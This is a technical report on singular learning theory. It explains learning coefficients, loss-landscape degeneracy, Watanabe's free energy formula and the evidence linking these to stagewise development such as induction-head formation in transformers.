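# Loss landscape degeneracy and stagewise development in transformers: what singular learning theory predicts and how far it has been tested

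## Training, loss landscapes and the idea of developmental stages

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes how Bayesian inference behaves in models, such as neural networks, where many different parameter settings give identical predictions. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory from the late 1990s onwards. Since about 2020, researchers at the University of Melbourne and the research organisation Timaeus have tried to use it to explain how networks acquire their abilities. They propose that training passes through distinct stages, and that measuring the shape of the loss around the network's current parameters can reveal them.

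### Parameters, loss and descent

A neural network computes a function that depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. Call the list $w$ and its length $d$. For an input $x$ the network gives a probability $p(y|x,w)$ to each possible output $y$. In a language model $x$ is a stretch of text and $y$ is the next token, a word or a piece of a word. The loss on a single example is $\ell(x,y;w) = -\log p(y|x,w)$, which is low when the network gives high probability to the output that actually occurs. Averaging it over examples gives two versions:

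$$L_n(w) = \frac{\ell(x_1,y_1;w) + \dots + \ell(x_n,y_n;w)}{n}, \qquad L(w) = \mathbb{E}\,\ell(x,y;w).$$

The empirical loss $L_n$ is the average loss over $n$ training examples, and the population loss $L$ is the average over the distribution that produced them. The theorems concern the shape of $L$. Computing $L$ exactly for real text would take unlimited data, but $L_n$ is a noisy estimate of it.

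The loss can be pictured as a landscape whose height at each parameter setting is the loss there. A local minimum is a point with no lower point nearby. Models are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD computes the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of examples and moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that decreases this loss fastest: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w)$. The learning rate $\eta$ controls the step size. Each training run follows one path through the landscape to a final parameter setting, and the random choice of batches makes that path noisy.

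Bayesian inference begins with a prior $\varphi(w)$, a probability distribution over parameters, and reweights it by how well each parameter fits the data. The resulting posterior is proportional to $\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}$ and concentrates where the loss is low as $n$ grows. Unlike gradient-based training, this procedure has no path or step size. Much of the research programme depends on how closely the two procedures resemble each other.

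### A transformer and its induction circuit

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, holds a vector of numbers for each token of its input, and every layer adds something to those vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that, broadly, attention heads carry information between positions in the text, while blocks called MLPs transform the vector at each position separately. For each position, a head computes weights that sum to one over that position and the earlier ones. It then adds to the position's vector a mixture of information drawn mainly from the positions with large weights.

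Later tokens in a text are easier to predict than early ones because there is more context to use. This improvement within a single input, without any change to the model's parameters, is called in-context learning. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a good guess at the next token is "sat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain how two attention heads in different layers produce that guess. The earlier head copies information about the previous token into each position, so the vector at "sat" records that "cat" came before it. At the second "cat", the later head gives the most weight to positions whose recorded previous token is "cat". Here that position is "sat", so the head raises the probability of "sat" as the next token. The same mechanism works for any pair of tokens, even in random sequences. The two heads form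 an induction circuit, and the later one is called an induction head. An ordinary transformer with a single layer cannot form this circuit, because the later head needs the earlier head's output as input.

### Why a network's minimum is not a bowl

Classical statistics assumes that each distribution has exactly one parameter setting. In a bell curve with unknown mean, for example, any change to the mean shifts the curve. A statistical model is regular if different parameter settings always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how strongly small parameter changes alter the predictions, so the second condition means that moving the parameters in any direction changes the predictions to first order. A model that fails either condition is singular.

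In a regular model the population loss near its minimum $w^*$ looks like a bowl,

$$L(w) \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-w^*)^{\top} H (w-w^*),$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. A good deal of textbook statistics follows from that picture. With enough data the posterior becomes a Gaussian centred close to $w^*$, and statisticians can replace it by that Gaussian, a shortcut called the Laplace approximation. Every parameter then adds the same penalty for complexity, $\tfrac{1}{2}\log n$, which is how the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) arrives at its score of $nL_n + \tfrac{d}{2}\log n$. By that score one should almost never choose a deep network, since $d$ is enormous. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, trace the mistake to the derivation, which needs a regular model.

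A network with two hidden units is enough to break the assumption. Let

$$f(x) = q_1\,\sigma(w_1x+b_1) + q_2\,\sigma(w_2x+b_2), \qquad \sigma(z)=\max(0,z).$$

If the outgoing weight $q_2$ is zero, $w_2$ and $b_2$ can take any values without changing $f$, so a plane of parameters computes the same function. If the two units are duplicates, with $w_1=w_2$ and $b_1=b_2$, only the sum $q_1+q_2$ matters, so raising $q_1$ and lowering $q_2$ by the same amount leaves $f$ unchanged. The ReLU activation function also satisfies $\sigma(az)=a\,\sigma(z)$ for any positive $a$, so multiplying $w_1$ and $b_1$ by $a$ and dividing $q_1$ by $a$ leaves $f$ unchanged. Murfet and colleagues use this rescaling to show that the Fisher information matrix of a feedforward ReLU network is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights.

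These freedoms are not equally interesting. Rescaling is available almost everywhere in the landscape, so a suitable change of coordinates would largely remove it. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at Melbourne, calls such symmetries "boring" in Filan's podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Idle and duplicate units, by contrast, occur only where a smaller network could compute the same function. Simple functions therefore tend to leave more freedom to change the weights than complicated ones do, and the theory relies on the way this freedom varies across the landscape.

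Flat directions can also cross. Suppose the model is $f(x)=abx$ with two parameters, and the correct function is zero. With squared error, the loss exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to $a^2b^2$, which is zero along both axes. Starting where the axes cross, moving along either one leaves the loss unchanged, but changing both parameters at once raises it. Every second derivative is zero at the crossing, so no quadratic bowl approximates the loss, even very close to that point. Such points are the singularities that give the theory its name. They are also common outside neural networks. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, lists mixture models, matrix factorisations and Boltzmann machines among the singular models, and holds that almost all models that extract hidden structure are singular.

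Murfet and colleagues tested how much this matters by applying the Laplace approximation to small ReLU networks. They froze the early layers at their trained values, treated the 18 parameters of the last two layers as uncertain, and compared several approximations to the Bayesian prediction. The Laplace approximation gave errors on new data at least ten times as large as the others. Singularity may not be the whole reason, because the approximation also did far worse than the single trained parameter setting when applied to the last layer alone, where they had expected it to be sound.

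### Stages in training

The idea that networks develop in stages is older than modern deep learning. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces it back to work from 1996. Interest in the idea revived after researchers found sudden changes in large networks. Olsson and colleagues reported the best-studied example in 2022.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and compared the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the gap stayed below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. It reached roughly 0.4 by 5 billion and stayed there, with little difference between small and large models. A nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural, and a gap of 0.4 means that the correct token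 typically gets about one and a half times the probability late in the text that it gets early on. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a small bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, a model after the transition predicted the last piece of "Dursleys" much better than before, because the name had already appeared. It predicted "Potter" in "Mrs Potter" worse, because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" both times before.

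The timing alone could be a coincidence or have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the models. They altered the attention heads so that each could use information about the previous token directly, which makes the circuit possible in one layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated nearly all of their in-context learning. For large models they had only correlations, some based on as few as 15 checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters). They acknowledged that a more general skill, such as combining the outputs of successive layers, might have appeared at the same time and produced both the induction heads and the in-context learning.

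*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) later reproduced the jump under tighter control, training small transformers to give an item the label it had carried earlier in the same input. The networks first chose at random between the two labels present. Then, as induction heads formed, the loss fell abruptly almost to zero and accuracy reached 99.99%. Barez and colleagues report, however, that many of the individual heads in this experiment developed gradually, and that the sharp drop came from their combined effect.

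The choice of metric can also exaggerate or hide sudden changes. A score that counts only perfect answers may jump while the underlying probabilities rise gradually. The overall loss averages over so many kinds of prediction that a sudden improvement in one of them isn't visible. Olsson and colleagues could see their transition clearly because they already knew which ability to score. Hoogland and colleagues wanted an indicator that doesn't require such knowledge, and chose the degeneracy of the loss landscape. In their work and the rest of this report, a stage is a stretch of training between two plateaus in the curve of the estimated learning coefficient, which falls as degeneracy rises. By this definition, they counted five stages in a language model with about three million parameters.

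### A theorem, a conjecture and a measurement

Watanabe (1999), in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, proved that the penalty for complexity in singular models grows as $\lambda \log n$, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. Because $2\lambda$ is smaller than the number of parameters, the BIC formula penalises such models too heavily. His 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, set out the full theory. Murfet, Wei and colleagues applied it to deep learning in 2020 and identified two obstacles. Nobody could estimate $\lambda$ for a large network, and nobody knew how SGD relates to the posterior. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined a version of $\lambda$ for the neighbourhood of a single parameter setting and a sampling method to estimate it, which they ran on networks of up to 100 million parameters.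 Hoogland and colleagues then applied the method to transformers at many points during training, but the relation between SGD and the posterior remained an open question.

So the claim that singular learning theory explains stages in transformers is really three claims, with very different support.

The theorem applies only to Bayesian inference. Under certain technical conditions, the posterior weight of a region of parameters depends, to leading order, on the lowest loss in the region and on its learning coefficient, and the loss matters more as the sample grows. The posterior can therefore shift quite suddenly from a degenerate region to a less degenerate one with lower loss. But Murfet pointed out to Filan that the formula omits smaller terms, which nobody knows in full and which could in principle prevent these transitions in a real system.

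The conjecture is that SGD does something similar, with training steps in place of sample size. In 2024 Murfet called this "not a theoretically justified step". The posterior weights every region of the landscape at once, partly by volume, whereas SGD follows a single path from its starting point. Hoogland and colleagues therefore treat the Bayesian process as an analogy that motivates their method, and they call their evidence "suggestive".

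The measurement claim, that plateaus in the estimated learning coefficient mark off real changes in what a network computes, depends on assumptions of its own. The learning coefficient is a property of minima, and a network in mid-training is not normally at one. The true value for a language model is also unknown, so Murfet trusts changes in the estimate more than its absolute size. As of November 2026, Barez and colleagues still describe the evidence as largely retrospective. Researchers find a transition in the curve after training and match it to a known event, and nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition in advance.

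Any of these can fail without the others failing. If degeneracy turns out not to affect SGD, the theorem still holds. The estimated coefficient might also change whenever a network reorganises, simply because the sampling probes the nearby loss. The estimate would then be useful but would give the Bayesian account little support. A match between plateaus and new abilities in a transformer is therefore direct evidence about the measurement but only indirect evidence about the conjecture. Testing the conjecture directly requires networks small enough to work out where the posterior moves and compare that with the path of SGD.

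## The learning coefficient: measuring degeneracy by volume

The theorem, the conjecture and the measurement all depend on the learning coefficient $\lambda$, the number multiplying $\log n$ in Watanabe's penalty for complexity. It also has a geometric meaning. Near a minimum of the population loss, the parameters whose loss is within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the minimum value fill some volume, and $\lambda$ describes how fast that volume shrinks as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. In a degenerate region the volume shrinks slowly and $\lambda$ is small.

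### Definition

Let $w^*$ be a local minimum of the population loss $L$. Let $B$ be a ball centred on $w^*$, small enough that the loss inside it never falls below $L(w^*)$. Define

$$V(\varepsilon) = \text{volume of } \{\,w \in B : L(w) - L(w^*) < \varepsilon\,\}.$$

Watanabe found the general form of this volume for losses that are analytic, meaning that near every point they equal their own Taylor series. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero,

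$$V(\varepsilon) \sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

for some positive constant $c$. The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, which is always a positive rational number. The whole number $m$, at least 1, is the multiplicity. When $m=1$ the logarithm drops out and the volume is simply proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda$. Algebraic geometers studied the same exponent under the name real log canonical threshold.

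This $\lambda$ is called the local learning coefficient (LLC) because the ball surrounds one minimum. Using the whole parameter space instead of the ball gives the global coefficient, which is the smallest LLC among the global minima. Lau and colleagues also interpret $\lambda$ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ is halved. The coefficient depends on the data as well as the network, because changing the data distribution changes $L$.

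### Examples by hand

With one parameter and $L=w^2$, the loss is below $\varepsilon$ exactly when $|w|<\sqrt\varepsilon$. This interval has length $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$. If $L=100w^2$, the interval is ten times shorter for every $\varepsilon$, but its length is still proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda$ is still $\tfrac12$. The learning coefficient therefore does not measure curvature.

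For $d$ parameters and $L=w_1^2+\dots+w_d^2$, the region is a ball of radius $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Its volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, so $\lambda=d/2$. Every regular model has this value, which matches the BIC penalty of $\tfrac12\log n$ per parameter.

A parameter that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. For example, take $L=w_1^2$ on the square where both parameters run from $-1$ to $1$. The low-loss region is a strip of area $4\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$ even though there are two parameters. The loss $L=(u+v)^2$ also has $\lambda=\tfrac12$. It depends on both parameters, but raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount leaves it unchanged, so the low-loss region is a diagonal strip. The outgoing weights of two duplicate hidden units can be traded off in the same way.

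Flatter minima have smaller exponents. If $L=w^4$, the interval has length $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda=\tfrac14$. At a tolerance of $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$, this interval is a hundred times as long as the one for $w^2$.

The crossing from the previous section, where the model $f(x)=abx$ has to fit the zero function, has a loss proportional to $w_1^2w_2^2$. The low-loss region is where $|w_1w_2|<\sqrt\varepsilon$, a cross-shaped area along both axes. In one quarter of the square, its area is

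$$\sqrt\varepsilon+\int_{\sqrt\varepsilon}^{1}\frac{\sqrt\varepsilon}{w_1}\,dw_1=\sqrt\varepsilon+\tfrac12\sqrt\varepsilon\,\log(1/\varepsilon).$$

The second term dominates for small $\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $m=2$. The exponent is the same as for a single strip, but the logarithm makes the region about ten times as large at $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$. For $L=w_1^2w_2^4$, the same calculation over the whole square gives $8\varepsilon^{1/4}-4\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda=\tfrac14$ and $m=1$. The flatter direction determines the exponent.

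Minima with equal loss can have different coefficients. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, analyzes this family of losses point by point. For $w_1^2w_2^4$, every point on the line $w_2=0$ has $\lambda=\tfrac14$, including the crossing, and the rest of the line $w_1=0$ has $\lambda=\tfrac12$. For $w_1^2w_2^2$, $\lambda=\tfrac12$ at every minimum, and only the multiplicity rises at the crossing. Larsson interprets $\lambda$ as half the codimension of the set of minima, which is how many fewer dimensions the set has than the full space. At singular points this codimension can be a fraction.

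Some general rules make larger examples manageable. Hirose (2023), in *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, collects them:

- If the loss is a sum of two parts that share no parameters, their coefficients add, and the multiplicity is $m_1+m_2-1$.
- If it is a product of two such parts, $\lambda$ is the smaller of the two coefficients. When they are equal, the multiplicities add.
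- If one loss always lies between two positive constant multiples of another, the two have the same $\lambda$ and $m$.

### Turning any loss into monomials

These examples were easy because each loss was a product of powers, or became one after a simple step. Most losses aren't like that near a singular point, where sets of minima may cross, touch or come to a sharp tip. But in 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved a theorem, called resolution of singularities, that lets us rewrite any analytic loss in this form near a minimum. In suitable new coordinates, usually defined on several overlapping patches, the loss minus its minimum value is a single product of powers times a factor that is never zero. The new coordinates separate tangled branches of the set of minima, but they also stretch or squeeze volume, which the calculation has to take into account.

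Suppose that in one patch the loss is $u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$ and the coordinate change multiplies volume by $|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}|$. For a single coordinate, the weighted volume of the region $u^{2k}<\varepsilon$ is proportional to

$$\int_0^{\varepsilon^{1/2k}}u^h\,du \;\propto\; \varepsilon^{(h+1)/2k}.$$

The learning coefficient is the smallest value of $(h_j+1)/2k_j$ over all coordinates and patches. The multiplicity is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that attain this value. For example, substituting $w_1=u$ and $w_2=uv$ into the loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$ gives $u^2(1+v^2)$, with volume factor $|u|$. So $\lambda=(1+1)/2=1$, the expected value for two quadratic directions.

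Hironaka's theorem guarantees that such coordinates exist, but finding them is extremely hard for a loss with many parameters, and nobody has done it for most networks.

### A network of two matrices

The smallest interesting network multiplies its input by a $2\times2$ matrix $A$ and then by another, $B$, with no activation function between them. It has eight parameters, so a regular model of that size would have $\lambda=4$. If the data come from a true matrix $T$ plus Gaussian noise, and the inputs vary in every direction, then the loss above its minimum lies between constant multiples of $\|BA-T\|^2$, the sum of the squared entries of $BA-T$. By Hirose's third rule, we can find $\lambda$ from this simpler expression.

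If $T$ has rank 2, $A$ can be any invertible matrix, and $B$ must equal $TA^{-1}$. This leaves four free dimensions. The loss rises quadratically in the other four directions, so $\lambda=4/2=2$.

If $T$ has rank 1, a lemma that Hirose quotes reduces the loss to $c_1^2+c_2^2+c_3^2+a^2b^2$, and three more parameters have no effect. The three squares contribute $\tfrac32$ to $\lambda$, and $a^2b^2$, the crossing from before, contributes $\tfrac12$ with multiplicity 2. The total is again $\lambda=2$, now with $m=2$.

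If $T$ is zero, the network can produce it in several ways. One matrix can be zero while the other is invertible, in which case four directions raise the loss and the LLC is 2. Or both matrices can have rank 1, with $B$ mapping every output of $A$ to zero. These pairs form a five-dimensional set, so only three directions raise the loss and the LLC is $\tfrac32$, which is also the global coefficient.

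Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe worked out the general case in 2005. Their model, reduced-rank regression, has $M$ inputs, $H$ hidden units, $N$ outputs and a true matrix of rank $r$. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) notes that their result holds for every combination of the four numbers, and *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) credits them with the multiplicities too. In Hirose's statement,

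$$\lambda=\min_{s}\ \tfrac12\big[(N+M)r-r^2+s(N-r)+(M-r-s)(H-r-s)\big],$$

where $s$ runs from 0 to the smaller of $M-r$ and $H-r$. In the rank-0 case $s$ is the rank of $A$, and the bracket counts the directions that raise the loss. Setting all three layer sizes to 2 gives the following.

| Rank of the true matrix | Values for $s=0,1,2$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ | $d/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,\ \tfrac32,\ 2$ | $\tfrac32$ | 1 | 4 |
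| 1 | $2,\ 2$ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | $2$ | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The network has the smallest learning coefficient $\lambda$ when the true matrix is zero, the simplest function it can represent. But a more complicated function doesn't always have a larger $\lambda$. True matrices of rank 1 and rank 2 have the same $\lambda$ and differ only in multiplicity.

### What the Hessian misses

Researchers often measure the flatness of a minimum by the trace, the largest eigenvalue or the rank of the Hessian. The table compares these measures with $\lambda$ at minima of simple losses. Half the rank is the useful one to compare with $\lambda$, because the two are equal when the loss is purely quadratic.

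| Loss and minimum | Trace | Largest eigenvalue | Half the rank | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ at 0 | 2 | 2 | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac12$ |
| $100w^2$ at 0 | 200 | 200 | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac12$ |
| $w_1^2+\dots+w_{100}^2$ at 0 | 200 | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| $w^4$ at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $\tfrac14$ |
| $w_1^2w_2^2$ at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $\tfrac12$ |
| $(w_1w_2-1)^2$ at $(1,1)$ | 4 | 4 | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac12$ |
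| $(w_1w_2-1)^2$ at $(10,\,0.1)$ | 200.02 | 200.02 | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac12$ |

The trace adds up all the curvature, so it cannot distinguish one steep direction from a hundred shallow ones. The largest eigenvalue measures only the steepest direction, so it doesn't show how many others are equally steep. Both can also change when the weights change but the network's function does not. The last two rows of the table are minima of the model $f(x)=w_1w_2x$ fitted to the function $x$. The network computes the same function at both, but the trace differs by a factor of fifty. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) makes this objection using a product of three weights, where rescaling the weights can make a flat minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the output.

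A related measure, the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, comes from the Laplace approximation. Lau and colleagues point out that this logarithm is undefined at a degenerate minimum, because the determinant there is zero.

The rank of the Hessian is a better guide, and smooth changes of coordinates don't change it at a minimum of the loss. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) gives lower bounds on the number of zero eigenvalues at the minima of a network with three weight matrices. But a zero eigenvalue only shows that the loss doesn't rise quadratically in that direction. The loss could be flat there or rise as a fourth power, and those cases have different learning coefficients. In the two-matrix network with $T=0$, the Hessian has rank 0 when $A$ and $B$ are both zero, but $\lambda$ is $\tfrac32$.

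*A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) bounds this discrepancy for networks with polynomial activations. Let $d$ be the number of parameters left after removing the network's built-in symmetries, and let $r$ be the rank of the Hessian at a perfect fit. If no hidden unit is idle or redundant, then $\lambda$ is at most $(d+r)/4$. It is also at least $r/2$, because each quadratic direction contributes a half. So each zero eigenvalue that symmetry doesn't explain lowers $\lambda$ below $d/2$ by at least a quarter and at most a half. The rank alone cannot give a tighter range. It is also hard to determine in a large network, since many eigenvalues are close to zero but not exactly zero.

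### Changes of coordinates and finite tolerances

Unlike the trace, $\lambda$ stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates that has a smooth inverse. Lau and colleagues prove this by showing that, near the minimum, such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor between two positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. The new volume therefore lies between $c_1V(\varepsilon)$ and $c_2V(\varepsilon)$, so the exponent and multiplicity don't change. If the inverse isn't smooth, $\lambda$ can change. For example, substituting $w=u^3$, whose inverse isn't smooth at zero, turns $w^2$ into $u^6$ and lowers $\lambda$ from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac16$.

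This invariance has a cost. It holds only because $\lambda$ describes the limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, and no measurement reaches that limit. Consider

$$L=10^{-6}w^2+w^4.$$

Sufficiently close to zero, the quadratic term dominates, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$. But the two terms are equal at $w=10^{-3}$, where each is only $10^{-12}$. At tolerances well above that, the volume shrinks like $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so a measurement there would give about $\tfrac14$. In a real network with many nearly flat directions, an estimate from noisy sampling may therefore reflect the landscape at the scale of the noise instead of the exact $\lambda$.

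*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures the volume at a chosen cutoff instead of taking the limit. This allows it to compare separate regions of the landscape, such as regions where networks generalise well and regions where they generalise badly. The method can also replace the loss with a measure of change in the network's outputs, so it applies far from any minimum, where $\lambda$ is undefined. It keeps the constant $c$, which the learning coefficient discards. The result depends on the cutoff and the choice of coordinates.

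### Networks with exact values

Deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in turn, are the largest family with a known coefficient. The formula, which Aoyagi published in 2024, depends only on the layer sizes and the rank of the true matrix. Lau and colleagues evaluated it for randomly chosen networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers. The coefficient fell as depth increased, even though the deeper networks had more parameters.

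*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reported that nobody had calculated the coefficient for any deep nonlinear network. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) has since done so, using an algorithm that finds $\lambda$ exactly for any polynomial in two variables. In the networks it studies, every layer uses the same small matrix, built from two parameters, and the activation function squares its input. With one layer, the loss behaves like $s^2+t^4$, so the hand rules give $\tfrac12+\tfrac14=\tfrac34$. For two to five layers, the algorithm returned $\tfrac14$, $\tfrac3{28}$, $\tfrac1{20}$ and $\tfrac3{124}$. The coefficient probably falls because reusing the weights makes the loss vanish to a higher order at the origin, so these results are weak evidence about the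 effect of depth in networks whose layers have separate weights.

Other results for polynomial networks cover many parameters but mostly concern well-behaved points. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, study networks with one hidden layer of $K$ squaring units, $d$ inputs and $p$ outputs. At a typical solution, and as long as the hidden layer isn't too wide,

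$$\lambda=\tfrac12K(d+p-1).$$

Each unit has $d+p$ weights, and a rescaling symmetry makes one of them redundant, so this is the regular value $d/2$ with the symmetries taken out. Graziani proves a similar statement for polynomial networks of any depth. Further degeneracy appears only at special solutions, such as those with idle units. In a one-unit network computing $ba^rx^r$, where $r$ is at least 2, $\lambda$ is $\tfrac12$ if the true function is nonzero and $1/(2r)$ if it is zero.

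Graziani also points out that $\lambda$ need not drop at a singular point of the set of functions that a network can compute. If two smooth branches of the set meet at a function, each parameter setting that produces the function lies on only one branch, and its neighbourhood looks ordinary. The coefficient drops only if the map from parameters to functions loses rank at one of those settings.

For more familiar activation functions, the exact results cover only networks with one hidden layer. Some of these formulas predate the one that Cullen and colleagues present as the first closed formula for any nonlinear network. Hirose lists formulas for the tanh and Swish functions, and Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, credits Aoyagi with one for ReLU. Such formulas can be limited in scope. When the true function is zero, the tanh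 formula covers any number of hidden units if the network has one input, but at most four hidden units if it has more inputs.

Kurumadani's own contribution is an upper bound for a much wider class of three-layer networks (input, hidden and output). One example is a tanh network with one input and one output, $f(x)=\sum_i a_i\tanh(b_ix)$, where the true function is zero. Expanding $f$ in powers of $x$ gives coefficients proportional to $\sum_i a_ib_i$, $\sum_i a_ib_i^3$, $\sum_i a_ib_i^5$ and so on, all of which must vanish. The bound comes from counting these coefficients in order of their degree in $b$ (1, 3, 5 and so on) until the degrees add up to the number of incoming weights $b_i$. The last coefficient may count as a fraction, and the total count can't exceed the number of outgoing weights $a_i$. This count is an upper bound on $2\lambda$. With two hidden units, the degrees can add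 up to 2, so the first coefficient counts fully and the second counts as one third, which gives $\lambda\le\tfrac23$. With four units, the first two coefficients both count fully, so $\lambda\le1$. A regular model with the same eight parameters would have $\lambda=4$.

The bound agrees with the known exact values when there is one input, but it can be too high when there are more. For the two-matrix network with $T=0$, it gives 2, while the exact value is $\tfrac32$.

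Nobody knows the exact learning coefficient of a realistic transformer, and *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) calls exact computation in realistic settings "generally impossible". Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues point out that researchers who estimated coefficients for parts of transformers had no exact values to compare them with. Their algorithm could supply some exact values if all but two of the weights were frozen and the remaining loss were equivalent to a polynomial.

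## Why Bayesian learning is predicted to proceed in stages

Bayesian inference favours a region of parameters more strongly when its best parameters fit the data better, and when more of its parameters fit well. Fit matters more as data accumulate, so the posterior can jump from one region to another. Watanabe's free energy formula gives the sample size at which this should happen.

### The free energy of a region

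Take a region $W$ of parameter space, such as a ball around one local minimum $w^*$ of the population loss. After $n$ examples, its unnormalised posterior mass and its free energy are

$$Z_n(W)=\int_W e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw,\qquad F_n(W)=-\log Z_n(W).$$

A region with lower free energy has a larger share of the posterior. If one region's free energy is lower than another's by 5, it is $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, shows that when $K$ regions make up the whole space, the free energy of the full model is within $\log K$ of the lowest regional value. For a thousand regions, $\log K$ is only 6.9, so the full model's free energy is close to that of the lowest region.

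### From the volume law to the formula

The volume law from the previous section leads to the formula in a few lines. Suppose for the moment that the empirical loss equals the population loss and that the prior is constant near $w^*$. Group the parameters by their excess loss $t=L(w)-L(w^*)$, with $V(t)$ the volume of parameters whose excess is below $t$. Apart from the constant prior, the mass of the region is

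$$e^{-nL(w^*)}\int_0^\infty e^{-nt}\,dV(t).$$

The factor $e^{-nt}$ is close to 1 when the excess is well below $1/n$ and close to 0 when it is well above. So the integral is roughly $V(1/n)$, the volume of parameters whose loss is within $1/n$ of the minimum. To be more careful, integrate by parts, substitute $s=nt$ and insert $V(\varepsilon)\sim c\,\varepsilon^\lambda(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}$:

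$$\int_0^\infty e^{-s}\,V(s/n)\,ds\;\approx\;c\,n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}\int_0^\infty s^\lambda e^{-s}\,ds.$$

The last integral doesn't depend on $n$. Taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy formula:

$$F_n(W)=nL_n(w^*)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+R_n.$$

The remainder $R_n$ contains the prior, the constants and the sampling noise. It varies between data sets, but its distribution converges as $n$ grows. For the loss $L=w^2$, the integral is exactly $\sqrt{\pi/n}$, so the penalty is $\tfrac12\log n$, which is the usual BIC penalty for one parameter.

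This derivation ignored the noise, which is the difficult part of the proof. In his 2022 review, Watanabe writes the excess empirical loss, multiplied by $n$, as $nt-\sqrt{nt}\,A_n(w)$, where $A_n$ is a random function with mean zero. Most of the region's mass has $nt$ around 1, and there the noise changes the mass only by a factor that doesn't grow with $n$. But at the minima, $A_n$ has the form $0/0$. In the coordinates from Hironaka's theorem, the common factor cancels and $A_n$ has a proper limit. *Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020) reaches the same expansion by a different route, separating the distribution of the excess loss, which fixes the order in $n$, from the noise at a given excess.

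### Where the posterior switches

Let region $A$ be simple and region $B$ complex. The loss at $B$'s minimum is lower by $\Delta L$, and its learning coefficient is higher by $\Delta\lambda$. Leaving out the smaller terms, the logarithm of the posterior odds in favour of $B$ is

$$F_n(A)-F_n(B)\approx n\,\Delta L-\Delta\lambda\,\log n.$$

The first term grows in proportion to $n$ and the second only logarithmically, so $B$ must win in the end. The switch comes at the critical sample size, where

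$$\frac{n}{\log n}=\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}.$$

With a loss gap of 0.01 and a coefficient gap of 20, the right-hand side is 2,000 and the switch comes at about $n=19{,}800$.

| Examples $n$ | $B$'s advantage in fit, $n\,\Delta L$ | $A$'s advantage in volume, $\Delta\lambda\log n$ | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20.0 | 152.0 | $10^{57}$ to 1 for $A$ |
| 17,807 (10% below) | 178.1 | 195.7 | 48 million to 1 for $A$ |
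| 19,785 | 197.9 | 197.9 | even |
| 21,764 (10% above) | 217.6 | 199.8 | 58 million to 1 for $B$ |

$B$'s share of the posterior rises from 1% to 99% over about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the critical size, though neither region changes. The odds depend exponentially on the difference between two large numbers, so a slight shift in that difference produces a large change in the odds.

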